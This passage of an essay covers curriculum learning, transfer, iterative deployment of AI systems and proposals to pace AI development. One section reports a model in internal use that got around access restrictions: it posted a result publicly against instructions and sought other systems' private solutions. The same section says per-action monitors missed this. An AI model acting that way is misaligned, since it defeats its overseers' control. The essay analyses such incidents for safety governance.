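The easy problems may still have been useful in this experiment, because a random order includes them too. A model can learn from the easy problems while it still fails the others, and the others become learnable as it improves. Each model could also already solve some of the arithmetic problems at every level it was going to train on. The lowest starting success rate was about 4%, which is high enough for nearly half of all batches of 16 to contain a success.

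Starting with easy problems can even do harm. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write programs. When it started with easy problems, it progressed faster and did better on easy test problems, but it fell behind on harder ones. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave more balanced results. Starting with the hardest was slower, and results varied more between repeated runs. The researchers point out that a model's answers become less varied as reinforcement learning goes on. A model that spends the period when its answers are most varied on problems it can already solve may have little variety left when it needs to find the solution to a hard one. In a separate comparison, training on medium problems alone gave the best balance of speed and breadth, so it isn't clear that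 moving from medium to easy problems helped.

The order of training was decisive, however, in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small networks from scratch to continue number sequences. In some sequences each number was the sum of the previous two, and in others it was twice the last number plus three times the one before. (The arithmetic wrapped round at 127, as a clock's does at 12.) A network had to work out which rule applied with a tenth of the numbers hidden. A network trained on both rules from the start, with numbers hidden throughout, hadn't learned both after 1,200 passes through the data. A network that learned one rule before training on the other passed 98% accuracy, and so did one that learned both rules with nothing hidden and then practised with gaps. When nothing was hidden,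 joint training worked for at most three or four rules, while a four-layer network trained on the rules one at a time learned ten.

The rules seem to have interfered with each other. A shortage of rewards can't explain the result, because the networks received a correction for every number they predicted. In a related test, a network could learn the second rule from 30% of its possible examples, but failed when the researchers added 5% of the first rule's examples. Learning one rule properly before adding the next may avoid the stage at which partial knowledge of each interferes with learning the other.

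Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, found a different winner for each of three subjects. These are the shares of test problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved:

| Schedule | Sudoku | Maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 0.205 | 0.350 | 0.580 |
| Easy to hard, with half of each stage drawn at random | 0.190 | 0.390 | 0.582 |
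| Random | 0.164 | 0.353 | 0.607 |
| Chosen by measured transfer | 0.231 | 0.428 | 0.619 |

The last row is Ding and Ye's own method. At any point in training, one small adjustment to the model, g_easy, would reduce its errors on easy problems fastest, and another, g_hard, would do the same for hard problems. Both are written as lists of numbers. Ding and Ye measure how much a step for the hard problems helps with the easy ones by (g_easy · g_hard) / (g_easy · g_easy), where the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A result of 1 means that training on hard problems helps with the easy ones as much as training on them directly would. Zero means that it has no effect on the easy problems, and a negative number means that it makes the model worse at them.

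The hardest Sudoku puzzles scored high on this measure, so a model that moved on to them kept its earlier skills. The hardest maths and programming problems scored much lower, and a model that moved on to them needed to practise earlier problems again. Their method gives the model more practice on whichever earlier problems benefit least from the current ones. This convincingly explains why a strict sequence can fail through forgetting, but it gives less evidence on whether the easy problems helped the model learn the hard ones.

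Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found a modest advantage in training AI agents in the traditional order, with easy tasks before hard ones. They trained two models in five simulated settings, including a web shop and a household. Starting with easy tasks beat starting with hard ones in nine of the ten comparisons, and beat a mixture in seven, each time by less than four points.

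A curriculum therefore seems to matter most when a learner that faced everything at once would make no progress, either because it would never receive a reward or because the lessons would interfere with each other. A language model already trained on much of the internet rarely has either problem with school maths. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. The leading commercial systems are much larger and start with more skill, so they probably need a fixed order even less for tasks of this kind, though they may still need one for tasks at which they almost always fail.

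### Whether easy practice improves hard performance

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared models that had learned from easy questions with models that had learned from hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level science and maths. In most tests, training on easy questions improved scores on hard questions by 70% to 100% as much as training on hard questions did. For example, if a model answered 50% of hard questions correctly with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the easy training would have achieved 80% of the improvement.

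Some of the training consisted of showing the model eight or ten solved questions before it answered, which is unlikely to teach it college physics. Hase and colleagues suspected that the easy examples drew out knowledge the models already had. If so, their result helps developers who can't write reliable answers to hard questions, but it is weak evidence that a learner can build a hard skill from an easy one.

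In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) used competition maths problems at five levels of difficulty, with human solutions only for the lowest three. Their best results came from training an *evaluator*, a model that scores proposed solutions, on easy problems. It could still pick out good solutions to hard ones. When the evaluator helped choose among 1,024 attempts at each problem, a 34-billion-parameter model got 52.5% right across all five levels, compared with 46% for a plain majority vote among 256 attempts. Recognising a good solution is often easier than producing one, so skill at judging solutions may carry over further than skill at writing them.

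Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion. They estimated each question's difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula that examiners apply to school tests. It gives the chance of a right answer as 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)), so a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance. They divided each of six question sets into ten difficulty levels, trained a model on one level at a time, and tested it on the other nine. The gains were mostly confined to neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap grew. Across large gaps, the trained model sometimes did worse than it had with no training.

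Much of the disagreement comes from how each group defined "hard". Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures such as school grade, question length and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that these measures hardly track difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with model difficulty in one set of maths problems and −0.08 in another. If school grade were unrelated to how hard questions are for models, the third-grade and eighth-grade sets would contain the same mix of easy and hard questions for a model. Training on either set would help about equally with the other, and the researchers would report excellent transfer from easy to hard even though the eighth-grade questions were no harder for the model overall.

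The difficulty measure can't account for everything, though, because Hase and colleagues also tried one based on models' own errors and got similar results. Hase and colleagues' percentage can also look high when there is little to gain. On one set of school science questions, Kordi and colleagues found almost no benefit from training at any level, which is compatible with recovering 90% of a very small gain. Kordi and colleagues also trained on fairly little data, since dividing 1,170 science questions into ten equal levels leaves only 117 in each.

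The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. Mordig and colleagues found that imitation sometimes made models worse on problems harder than the ones they had trained on, while reinforcement learning generally made them better.

Xi and colleagues used reinforcement learning and defined a task's difficulty by how often a model succeeded in eight attempts. In the web shop, a seven-billion-parameter model that trained only on easy tasks improved from 17.4 to 77.5 on the hard ones. On household tasks, a smaller model improved from 8.0 to 82.0. The smaller model gained much less on questions that needed a search engine, rising from 6.5 to 16.9.

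But little of this improvement carried over to new settings. When Xi and colleagues moved an agent to settings it had never trained in, its average score changed by between −3.2 and +6.7 points. The larger model's score in the web shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after it trained in a simple grid world. Easy and hard tasks in the same shop share pages, commands and possible mistakes, and much of what the agents learned was probably how to operate the shop.

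Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* by keeping the problem the same and changing only its form. In one problem, preparing the vegetables for a salad takes 30 minutes, making the dressing takes 10, and combining them takes 5. The first two jobs can happen at the same time, so the shortest possible time is 35 minutes. The researchers also wrote each problem as a graph, where the answer is the length of the longest path from start to end, and as computer code.

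Models trained on one form of a problem got much better at that form but usually gained little or nothing on the others, and some got worse. One model that had learned to find longest paths in graphs was then given a written problem about going fishing, in which someone can buy a rod and bait at the same time. It added up all the times and answered 85 minutes instead of the correct 80. But when the researchers kept to a single form and trained models only on small problems, most methods improved performance on large ones.

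Practice in another form could still be useful preparation. A small model that spent 40 training steps on graphs and then 40 on written problems solved 78.2% of written test problems, compared with 69.8% when it spent all 80 steps on written problems. The graph practice therefore helped more than the same number of extra steps on written problems, although it had produced no visible benefit before the model saw its first written problem. The reverse order reached only 43.1%. Starting with code was worse than no preparation, but the researchers note that the model had not learned the code version well before it moved on.

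### What people carry from one task to another

Psychologists have studied the same question in people for over a century. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other sizes and shapes. The improvement carried over only in part, and unreliably. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task helps with another only to the extent that the two share "identical elements". Many schools at the time justified teaching Latin by saying it trained the mind in general, and the experiments weakened that claim.

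A shared element can be a principle as well as a movement or a fact. In 1908 Charles Judd described boys who threw darts at an underwater target. Only some of them had learned how water bends light. Both groups did equally well at first, but when Judd changed the target's depth, the boys who knew the principle adapted much faster.

Knowing the principle doesn't help someone who doesn't notice that it applies. In experiments that Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak published in the early 1980s, people had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions. About a tenth of people found it unaided, compared with about three in ten of those who had just read a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress along several roads. When the experimenters mentioned that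 the story might help, the figure rose to around three-quarters. These results suggest that people often need a hint, although Lin and colleagues, contrasting humans with their models, think people can carry a procedure into a new form after minimal exposure.

Psychologists call transfer to similar tasks "near" and transfer to very different ones "far". In 2002 Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued that researchers who disagreed about far transfer were often measuring different kinds of distance. A new task can belong to another subject, come years later, take place somewhere else, serve another purpose, involve other people, or arrive in another form, such as speech instead of writing. Restoring power after a blackout may draw on similar subject matter to fixing a street fault but differ in most of these other ways.

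Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet have combined the results of many studies of far transfer. Their 2016 analysis of chess lessons found a moderate benefit for children's maths and other abilities. But very few of those studies compared chess with another enjoyable new activity, so the benefit might have come from novelty or extra attention. Their 2019 review with colleagues, which also covered music lessons, video games and memory exercises, found that people improve at tasks like the ones they practise. The effect on very different tasks was about zero after adjustment for weak comparison groups and unpublished failures. Other researchers dispute this for music, including Emmanuel Bigand and Barbara Tillmann, who reanalysed the music data in 2022 and found a small benefit.

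These results are strong evidence against the idea that practising almost anything will make an agent more capable in general. They are weaker evidence against an ordinary curriculum, because a child who goes from addition to multiplication is relying on near transfer. People and language models learn in very different ways, so the human findings are a reason for caution about AI systems but aren't conclusive.

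### What the tasks have to share

The easier task has to involve a skill that the harder one also needs and that the learner hasn't yet mastered. Sancaktar and colleagues tried to guarantee this by working backwards from hard programming problems. One hard problem gives a set of places and the routes between them, and asks for the narrowest angle at each place that covers every direction in which a route leaves it. The medium version asks for the narrowest angle that covers a list of compass bearings, and the easy version asks for the angle between two bearings. In all three, the program has to handle the fact that 359° is next to 0°. Training a model on such chains of related problems helped it solve more of the medium and hard problems in them than training on unrelated problems of the same difficulty did. The benefit on separate tests was small, perhaps because the skills that a chain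 teaches are so specific.

The learner also has to recognise the part that the tasks share. Lin and colleagues' model could find the longest path through a graph, but it didn't treat the fishing trip as a graph. Varied practice may help. Sancaktar and colleagues' model did better on maths tests, for which it had not trained, when its 20,000 practice problems covered four kinds of programming task instead of one.

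Street faults are useful practice for the grid agent if a blackout involves the same switches, commands and maps, and if the agent would otherwise get those wrong. They are of little use if the hard part of a blackout is balancing several power stations, which no street fault requires. If street faults come with tidy reports but a blackout produces thousands of contradictory alarms, the agent may fail to apply even the skills it has.

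The earlier five-step example shows how much one unpractised step can matter. Suppose the agent has practised four of the steps until it gets each right 90% of the time, but no minor task includes the fifth, which it still gets right a quarter of the time. It will complete the restart in 16% of attempts, up from 0.1%. In a simulator, the agent can then learn the missing step quickly, because 94% of batches of 16 attempts will contain a success. But in a real blackout it has only one attempt, with about a five in six chance of failure.

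## The case for iterative deployment of AI systems

The grid company can give its agent extra practice at the fifth step of a restart only if it knows that the street jobs leave that step out. Developers of AI systems often don't know what their tests leave out until the system fails in real use. Supporters of iterative deployment conclude that real use should begin early and on a small scale. The developer tests a system, lets a few people use it, watches for failures and fixes them while they do little damage. It lets more people use the system, or gives the system more to do, only after those fixes.

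### Why tests miss failures

Some failures are too rare for a short test to catch reliably. Suppose the grid agent has a fault that spoils one street job in 1,000. A test of 200 jobs has an 82% chance of missing it. A trial on 3,000 real jobs has a 95% chance of exposing it, and about three jobs would be spoiled. If the company ran a million jobs before checking, about a thousand would be spoiled. A longer test could catch this fault too, but tests also differ from real use in ways their designers haven't thought of, and making them longer doesn't fix that. If every test job comes with an accurate map, the company won't learn what the agent does when the map is wrong, however many test jobs it runs.

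In its 2025 statement on safety and alignment (making systems behave as people intend), OpenAI wrote that it doesn't assume it can predict every future problem from theory, so it has to test its systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory. The company used to expect a sudden jump from AI systems that solve toy problems to a world-changing *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which usually means a system that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. If progress came in one jump, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous. OpenAI now thinks of the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

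This argument depends on how big each step is. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, said that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases systems often and changes little each time (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He doubted that OpenAI could always do this, since some new systems may be very different from earlier ones. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thinks several such jumps have already happened and that the most important are still to come. He expects greater ability to make some safety methods stop working at about the time it makes failures much more dangerous. He nevertheless supported iterative deployment at the time, provided developers use it partly to find out when to stop.

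OpenAI has described lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If the risks of a system became unacceptable, the company might restrict access to trusted users, or release technologies the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. Its disagreement with people who expect a first critical try is therefore mostly about how much warning one step gives of the next. They think at least one step will come with too little warning.

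### GPT-2 as a test case

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The model could write a few coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would misuse it, so in February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns). It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and about 1.5 billion in November.

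The gaps between releases gave outside researchers time to study the risks. A team at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the last two versions made it more inclined to release the full model. In August, it had said that its plans could change because of a partner's findings or misuse of the version it had just released.

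By November 2019, OpenAI had seen no strong evidence that GPT-2 was being misused, although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. Delaying the full model also protected people less over time, because more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had reproduced GPT-2, and other developers had released larger models before the final stage. OpenAI still completed the staged release, partly to give future developers a full example of one. It thought the field would need this procedure later, and it was practising it with a model that turned out to be fairly harmless.

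OpenAI's 2025 statement used GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that made sense when the company expected progress to come in one jump. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected publicly. Nolan reports him saying that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He also thought the new account put the burden of proof on people who raised concerns, because OpenAI would treat those concerns as alarmist and keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

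Brundage is largely right about the history, though the plan took shape more gradually than he suggests. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI first withheld the full model and moved to a "staged release" only in May. His point about the burden of proof matters more. Nobody knew in February 2019 that GPT-2 would do little harm, and releasing it in stages was a way to find out. Mowshowitz likewise writes that the concerns look silly only in hindsight. If a company treats each harmless release as proof that it was too careful, its precautions will be weakest when it reaches the first dangerous one.

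### A long-running model in limited use

OpenAI's July 2026 account of a model that can work alone for very long periods is a better example, because this time something went wrong. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI put it through the usual tests, then allowed limited, monitored use inside the company.

When earlier models hit a restriction on what they could access, they stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept looking for another way to finish the job, and sometimes got past the restriction. In one case it posted a result on a public website, although it had been told to post it only inside the company. In another, it tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. OpenAI's tests hadn't revealed this behaviour, and many of its controls were poorly suited to it because they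 checked one action at a time. Each action could look acceptable even when the sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained the new model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that follows the whole task and can pause the work until the user has looked at it, and made it easier for users to see what the model was doing.

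OpenAI tested the new monitoring by recreating a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards and was adjusting them to interrupt legitimate work less often.

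The case strongly supports the claim that real use can expose failures that a developer's tests miss. It also supports trying out the new system itself. OpenAI could have watched its older models for years without seeing this problem, because they gave up too soon to cause it. But this counts against the idea that developers learn from the current system how to make the next one safe. The new model persisted where older ones gave up, and that change was large enough to make some of the earlier lessons misleading.

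The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI found that doing better on the new tests led to safer behaviour in actual use, which suggests that the model had learned more than how to pass them. But the recreated situations covered only the kinds of failure that the company already knew about, and a few weeks without incidents are little evidence about failures that are rare or that need longer tasks. Nobody checked whether longer, more realistic tests could have found the same problems without giving the model real access. OpenAI has a method called Deployment Simulation for predicting a model's behaviour before release, so it evidently thinks that some lessons can be learned before real use.

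The failures were also unusually easy to learn from. In the case of the private solutions, the model told its user in comments that it was working around a control. A model that concealed such workarounds would give its developer fewer incidents to study. One failure, however, wasn't completely reversible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other people had already seen the result, a faster way to train a small language model, and used it in their own work. This did no obvious harm, but with a dangerous result, the same mistake would have been a high-stakes failure in a trial that was supposed to be minor.

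### Practice that only the world can provide

OpenAI's argument is about what the developer learns, whereas Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems themselves need real use to become skilled. He is responding to the prediction that once AI can do AI research, a data centre full of automated researchers will quickly produce a system better than people at everything. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed thinks an isolated system would keep improving at its own tests while its ability in the outside world lagged far behind.

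He starts by claiming that nobody gets good at most things without practice. Programming is a special case because the internet is full of programs, which are the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has only descriptions and advice. Training a model on these, he writes, is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't solve the problem, because many tasks have no examples to learn from.

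Reed gives two reasons why simulation can't replace real-world experience. First, a system without access to real results can't tell whether it is improving. Even in programming, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular test. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. For example, many customers don't know how they will respond to a new product until they see it. Reed compares this to the board game Twilight Imperium, for which he prepares for weeks, only to find his plans usually useless within five minutes of meeting the other players.

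If Reed is right, AI systems will have to start with small tasks whether or not a policy requires it. An AI system would have to do a great many ordinary jobs before it could run a large company, and everyone would have warning. He considers this good news. His view fits the evidence that AI agents improve a great deal in the settings where they train and very little in others.

Reed himself raises the most serious objection to his argument. People can start an unfamiliar job without having practised it, because they learn as they go. An AI system that learned quickly enough could do the same, and so might become highly capable soon after deployment. Reed replies that developers couldn't build such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. This reply seems inadequate, because it shows that a learner needs variety in its training but not that it needs experience of the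 particular task it will face, and developers may already have enough variety. OpenAI's long-running model disproved Erdős's conjecture although there were no earlier disproofs of it to practise on. But a mathematical proof can be checked without seeing how people react to it. Reed's argument is much stronger for tasks where other people's reactions determine success.

He also accepts an important exception. AI companies write software and do AI research themselves, so they can be their own customers in those fields. A model can get plenty of real practice at building better models without anyone outside the company using it.

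### Which use should come first

*Recursive self-improvement* is the use of AI models to build the next generation of AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (2026) argues that this process has sped up so much that developers should slow it down and give their safety work time to catch up. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time couldn't carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do these things, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, practice on a weaker system becomes useful once it shares the abilities that will make a stronger one dangerous.

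*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Häggström (2026) quotes the details in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait before using it to improve future models, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. Meanwhile, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own models.

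A waiting period doesn't guarantee that anyone learns anything, so others have proposed rules for what should happen during it. Earlier that month, Anna Wang's *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026) suggested that, for a fixed period, developers should do nothing with a new model except test it. Jacob Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* proposed that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. Dwarkesh Patel's *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026) combined public release with Amodei's wait, so a model would have to be in public use for at least 90 days before it helped build its successor.

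| Proposal | What may happen first | Length of the wait | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Safety tests only | 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | All other use inside the company |
| Amodei | Any use except improving future models | 60 to 90 days at first | Improving future models |
| Anthropic's experiment | Any use except improving future models | 14 days | Improving future models |
| Patel | Public use | At least 90 days | Building the model's successor |

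Patel thinks companies should build safeguards against misuse for weapons or cyberattacks before they release a model, and that the public version could refuse to do advanced AI research. He argues that a company that doesn't trust its safeguards enough for public use should trust them even less when the model is building its successor. A fault at that stage could spread to the next model, which would be able to do everything the current one can and more. He also expects companies to wait longer and longer to release their best models unless a rule stops them, because preparing a model for the public slows down research and releasing one that replaces workers may provoke governments.

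Adam Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, sums up the proposal as taking the lower-stakes risk before the higher-stakes one. That order makes sense if public use has lower stakes, which depends on the model. A model that obeys every instruction might be reasonably safe when used by a company's own researchers but disastrous when used by someone who wants a biological weapon. Patel would answer that if a company's monitors can't catch a model helping with a weapon, nobody should trust them to catch it tampering with its successor's training. That is a good reason to doubt the monitors, but it doesn't reduce the danger from the weapon.

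Yedidia found the essay persuasive overall, but he was less convinced that a public period without trouble would be strong evidence that a model is safe for building its successor. A calculation like the one for the street test supports him. Suppose a company is 80% confident that its model is safe for that use. Suppose also that 99% of safe models get through 90 days of public use without trouble, and so do 90% of unsafe ones, because most of their faults appear only in AI research. Getting through the 90 days without trouble would then raise the company's confidence to 81%. If only 20% of unsafe models got through, its confidence would rise to 95%.

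Trouble is much more informative than a quiet 90 days. In the first case, it would lower the company's confidence from 80% to 29%, though it would happen less than 3% of the time. So Patel's rule could be worth having for those few cases, even if Yedidia is right about the rest. The danger is that a company will treat a quiet 90 days as permission to go ahead.

One of Patel's own precautions makes the quiet period less informative. If the public version of a model refuses to do advanced AI research, public use provides no direct evidence of how the model behaves when it does such research. The company might still learn whether the model follows instructions and respects limits in general. But the long-running model shows how much this can depend on the task's length and difficulty, and most public users won't ask a model to work alone for a week.

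### Too little time to learn

A company can benefit from a small failure only if it has time to respond, and competition may not allow that time. By November 2026, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment work. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

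The effect on overall progress is probably much smaller. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He thinks this figure is slightly too low. He also estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait for all new models would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model to study a later milestone, superintelligence, and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly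 worse.

These figures don't directly measure how much anyone would learn. A 60-day wait gives a developer 60 days to observe each new model, even if it hardly changes the date of superintelligence. That could be enough time to find a fault and repair a monitor, but probably not to develop a new way of training models, which the most important faults may require.

The usual reply is that governments should make every company wait, so that none falls behind by being careful. Governments can already influence releases to some extent. In June 2026, the American government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). Lifland supports waiting periods but doesn't think domestic rules will be enough. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years, much longer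 than the American lead over China, so he thinks the two countries will probably have to coordinate. He does see some value in Anthropic's 14-day wait as practice for longer ones. Häggström is scathing about it. He calculates that if there are six more generations of models before humans lose control, waiting 14 days for each adds up to 84 days. He also thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop whether or not its competitors do.

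Companies also have commercial reasons to release their systems. Mowshowitz believes that OpenAI's iterative deployment is mainly a business decision, and that safety considerations also supported it only by coincidence. If he is right, a company's past willingness to release systems in stages is little evidence that it will hold one back when safety and commercial interests conflict. Deciding in advance which findings will stop a release would help.

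### Repairing symptoms

Another criticism is that developers may fix the failures they see and leave the causes in place. OpenAI responded to its long-running model's failures partly by training it to remember instructions, which addressed one cause. It also used a monitor, which stops unwanted actions but doesn't change the tendency that produces them.

OpenAI's answer is to use many safeguards at once, so that a failure has to get through all of them. This works well if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Mowshowitz worries that they won't, because a model capable enough to get round one will probably be able to get round the rest. He suggests counting several layers as perhaps one extra chance to prevent a disaster.

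Fixing a symptom can still be worthwhile, because it may prevent harm while researchers look for the cause, and the incident gives them something to study. But the developer needs to know whether it has fixed the symptom or the cause. One way to find out is to hold some incidents out of training and test the model on them. If the model improves on the incidents it trained on but still fails on the others, the developer has probably fixed only a symptom.

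### Harm to the people outside

Public releases let developers learn from failures that other people suffer. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". He said gradual releases could expose people to harmful behaviour before the company had dealt with it. The psychologist Gary Marcus called the approach an excuse for releasing systems without first testing them properly in isolation.

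Supporters can reply that a first step needn't involve the public. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers who use the model on the developer's own computers, so that the developer can update or withdraw it if there is a problem. A flaw found at this stage may also do less harm than the same flaw in a more capable system later. Mowshowitz similarly thinks developers can responsibly go further with a closed release than with an open one, because they have better options if something goes wrong. This is a good reply to Chaudhry, but it also limits what supporters can claim from OpenAI's best example, the long-running model. OpenAI used that model only inside the company, so the example supports small private trials much better than public launches.

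Even a closed release may be hard to reverse. In 2022 Stability AI planned to let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the company's computers before it published the model's *weights*, the numbers needed to run a copy. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked twelve days after the first stage began. Once people have copies, the developer can't take the model back. In some economists' models, slower adoption is better when a technology's harms may be irreversible.

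Withdrawing a product doesn't undo its effect on competitors either. Mowshowitz thinks the main effects of releasing ChatGPT were a huge increase in the use of language models and in spending on them, and a lot of money and attention for OpenAI. OpenAI could have switched ChatGPT off a month later, but its rivals would still have seen how many people wanted a chatbot.

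## Start with the hardest or most important problem instead

After two years of successful street jobs, the grid company could discover that its agent can't keep several power stations in balance, a skill no street job requires. If the company had started with balancing the stations, it might have found the problem in the first month.

### The monkey and the pedestal

Astro Teller runs X, an arm of Google's parent company that tries to develop very ambitious inventions. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare while standing on a pedestal. He thinks the team should spend no time on the pedestal. But he expects some people to build it first, because the boss will soon ask how things are going, and it's better to have a nice pedestal to show than a list of reasons why monkeys are hard to teach.

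Foghorn, a team at X, had a way to turn seawater into carbon-neutral fuel. Making the fuel was fairly straightforward, and the hard question was whether it could compete on price within five years. The team focused on that question and eventually ended its own project, which freed money for other projects.

Success with the easy part is also weak evidence that the whole project will succeed. If part A has a 95% chance of working, part B has a 40% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that both will work is 38%. Completing A raises it to 40%, whereas completing B would raise it to 95%. A team that has finished A can truthfully say that half the parts are ready, but it has learned little about whether the project will succeed.

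### Which part to test first

Ignoring the pedestal completely goes too far, because some easy parts are very cheap to test. Suppose testing A costs 10, testing B costs 40, and the company will abandon the project as soon as either part fails. If it tests A first, it pays 10, then another 40 in the 95% of cases where A works, for an average of 48. If it tests B first, it pays 40, then another 10 in the 40% of cases where B works, for an average of 44. Testing B first saves money only because the company finds out sooner about projects that will fail, since it pays for both tests in either order when both parts work.

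If A instead costs only 2, the average cost is 40 when A is tested first and 40.8 when B is tested first. The easy part should therefore go first, even though it will almost certainly pass.

The general rule is to divide each test's cost by its chance of failure and run the tests from the lowest ratio to the highest. B's ratio is about 67. A's is 200 when it costs 10, but 40 when it costs 2. If c is a test's cost and q is its chance of failure, testing A and then B costs c_A + (1 − q_A)c_B on average, and the reverse order costs c_B + (1 − q_B)c_A. The first is smaller exactly when c_A/q_A is smaller than c_B/q_B. In a longer list, swapping two neighbours that are in the wrong order therefore lowers the average cost, and repeating this puts the whole list in order.

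Grieshop (1972), in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*, traces the problem to a 1959 paper by Price on inspecting goods. Price would have compared every possible order, over 3.6 million for ten tests. Mitten then proved that the ratios give the answer directly. Miller adapted the rule to a proposed scheme for basic training in the US Army. Under this rule, the Army would spend the least on recruits who eventually fail if it began with the subjects that eliminate the most recruits per dollar. Miller assumed that a recruit's chance of passing one subject doesn't depend on which subjects came before, but supporters of a curriculum would deny that.

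The simple rule also breaks down when some tests have to come before others. Ünlüyurt (2025), in *Sequential testing problem*, reviews work on this case and on tests whose results depend on one another. Both can make the best order very hard to calculate. A small example shows how a prerequisite changes the answer. Suppose the agent can't attempt B until it has learned A, which again costs 10, and there is a third part, C, which costs 30 and fails 30% of the time. C's ratio is 100 and A's is 200, so C would seem to come before A. But these are the average costs of the three orders that remain possible:

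| Order | Average cost |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 59.4 |
| C, A, B | 63.6 |
| A, C, B | 65.1 |

The company should start with A, the part least likely to fail, because A lets it reach B soonest. This is a good reason to begin with easy tasks, but only those that the hard task requires.

### When one success is enough

The advice changes if A and B are two ways of doing the same thing and the company needs only one of them to work. With the original costs, trying A first costs 12 on average, because the company needs B only 5% of the time, while trying B first costs 46. The company should now divide each approach's cost by its chance of success and start with the lowest result, which here is the easier approach. So "start with the hardest" is often good advice for the necessary parts of a plan, but bad advice for alternative plans with the same payoff.

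Rival plans usually have different payoffs. The economist Martin Weitzman found the best order for that case too. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, describes an organisation that could develop two technologies but would use only one:

| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
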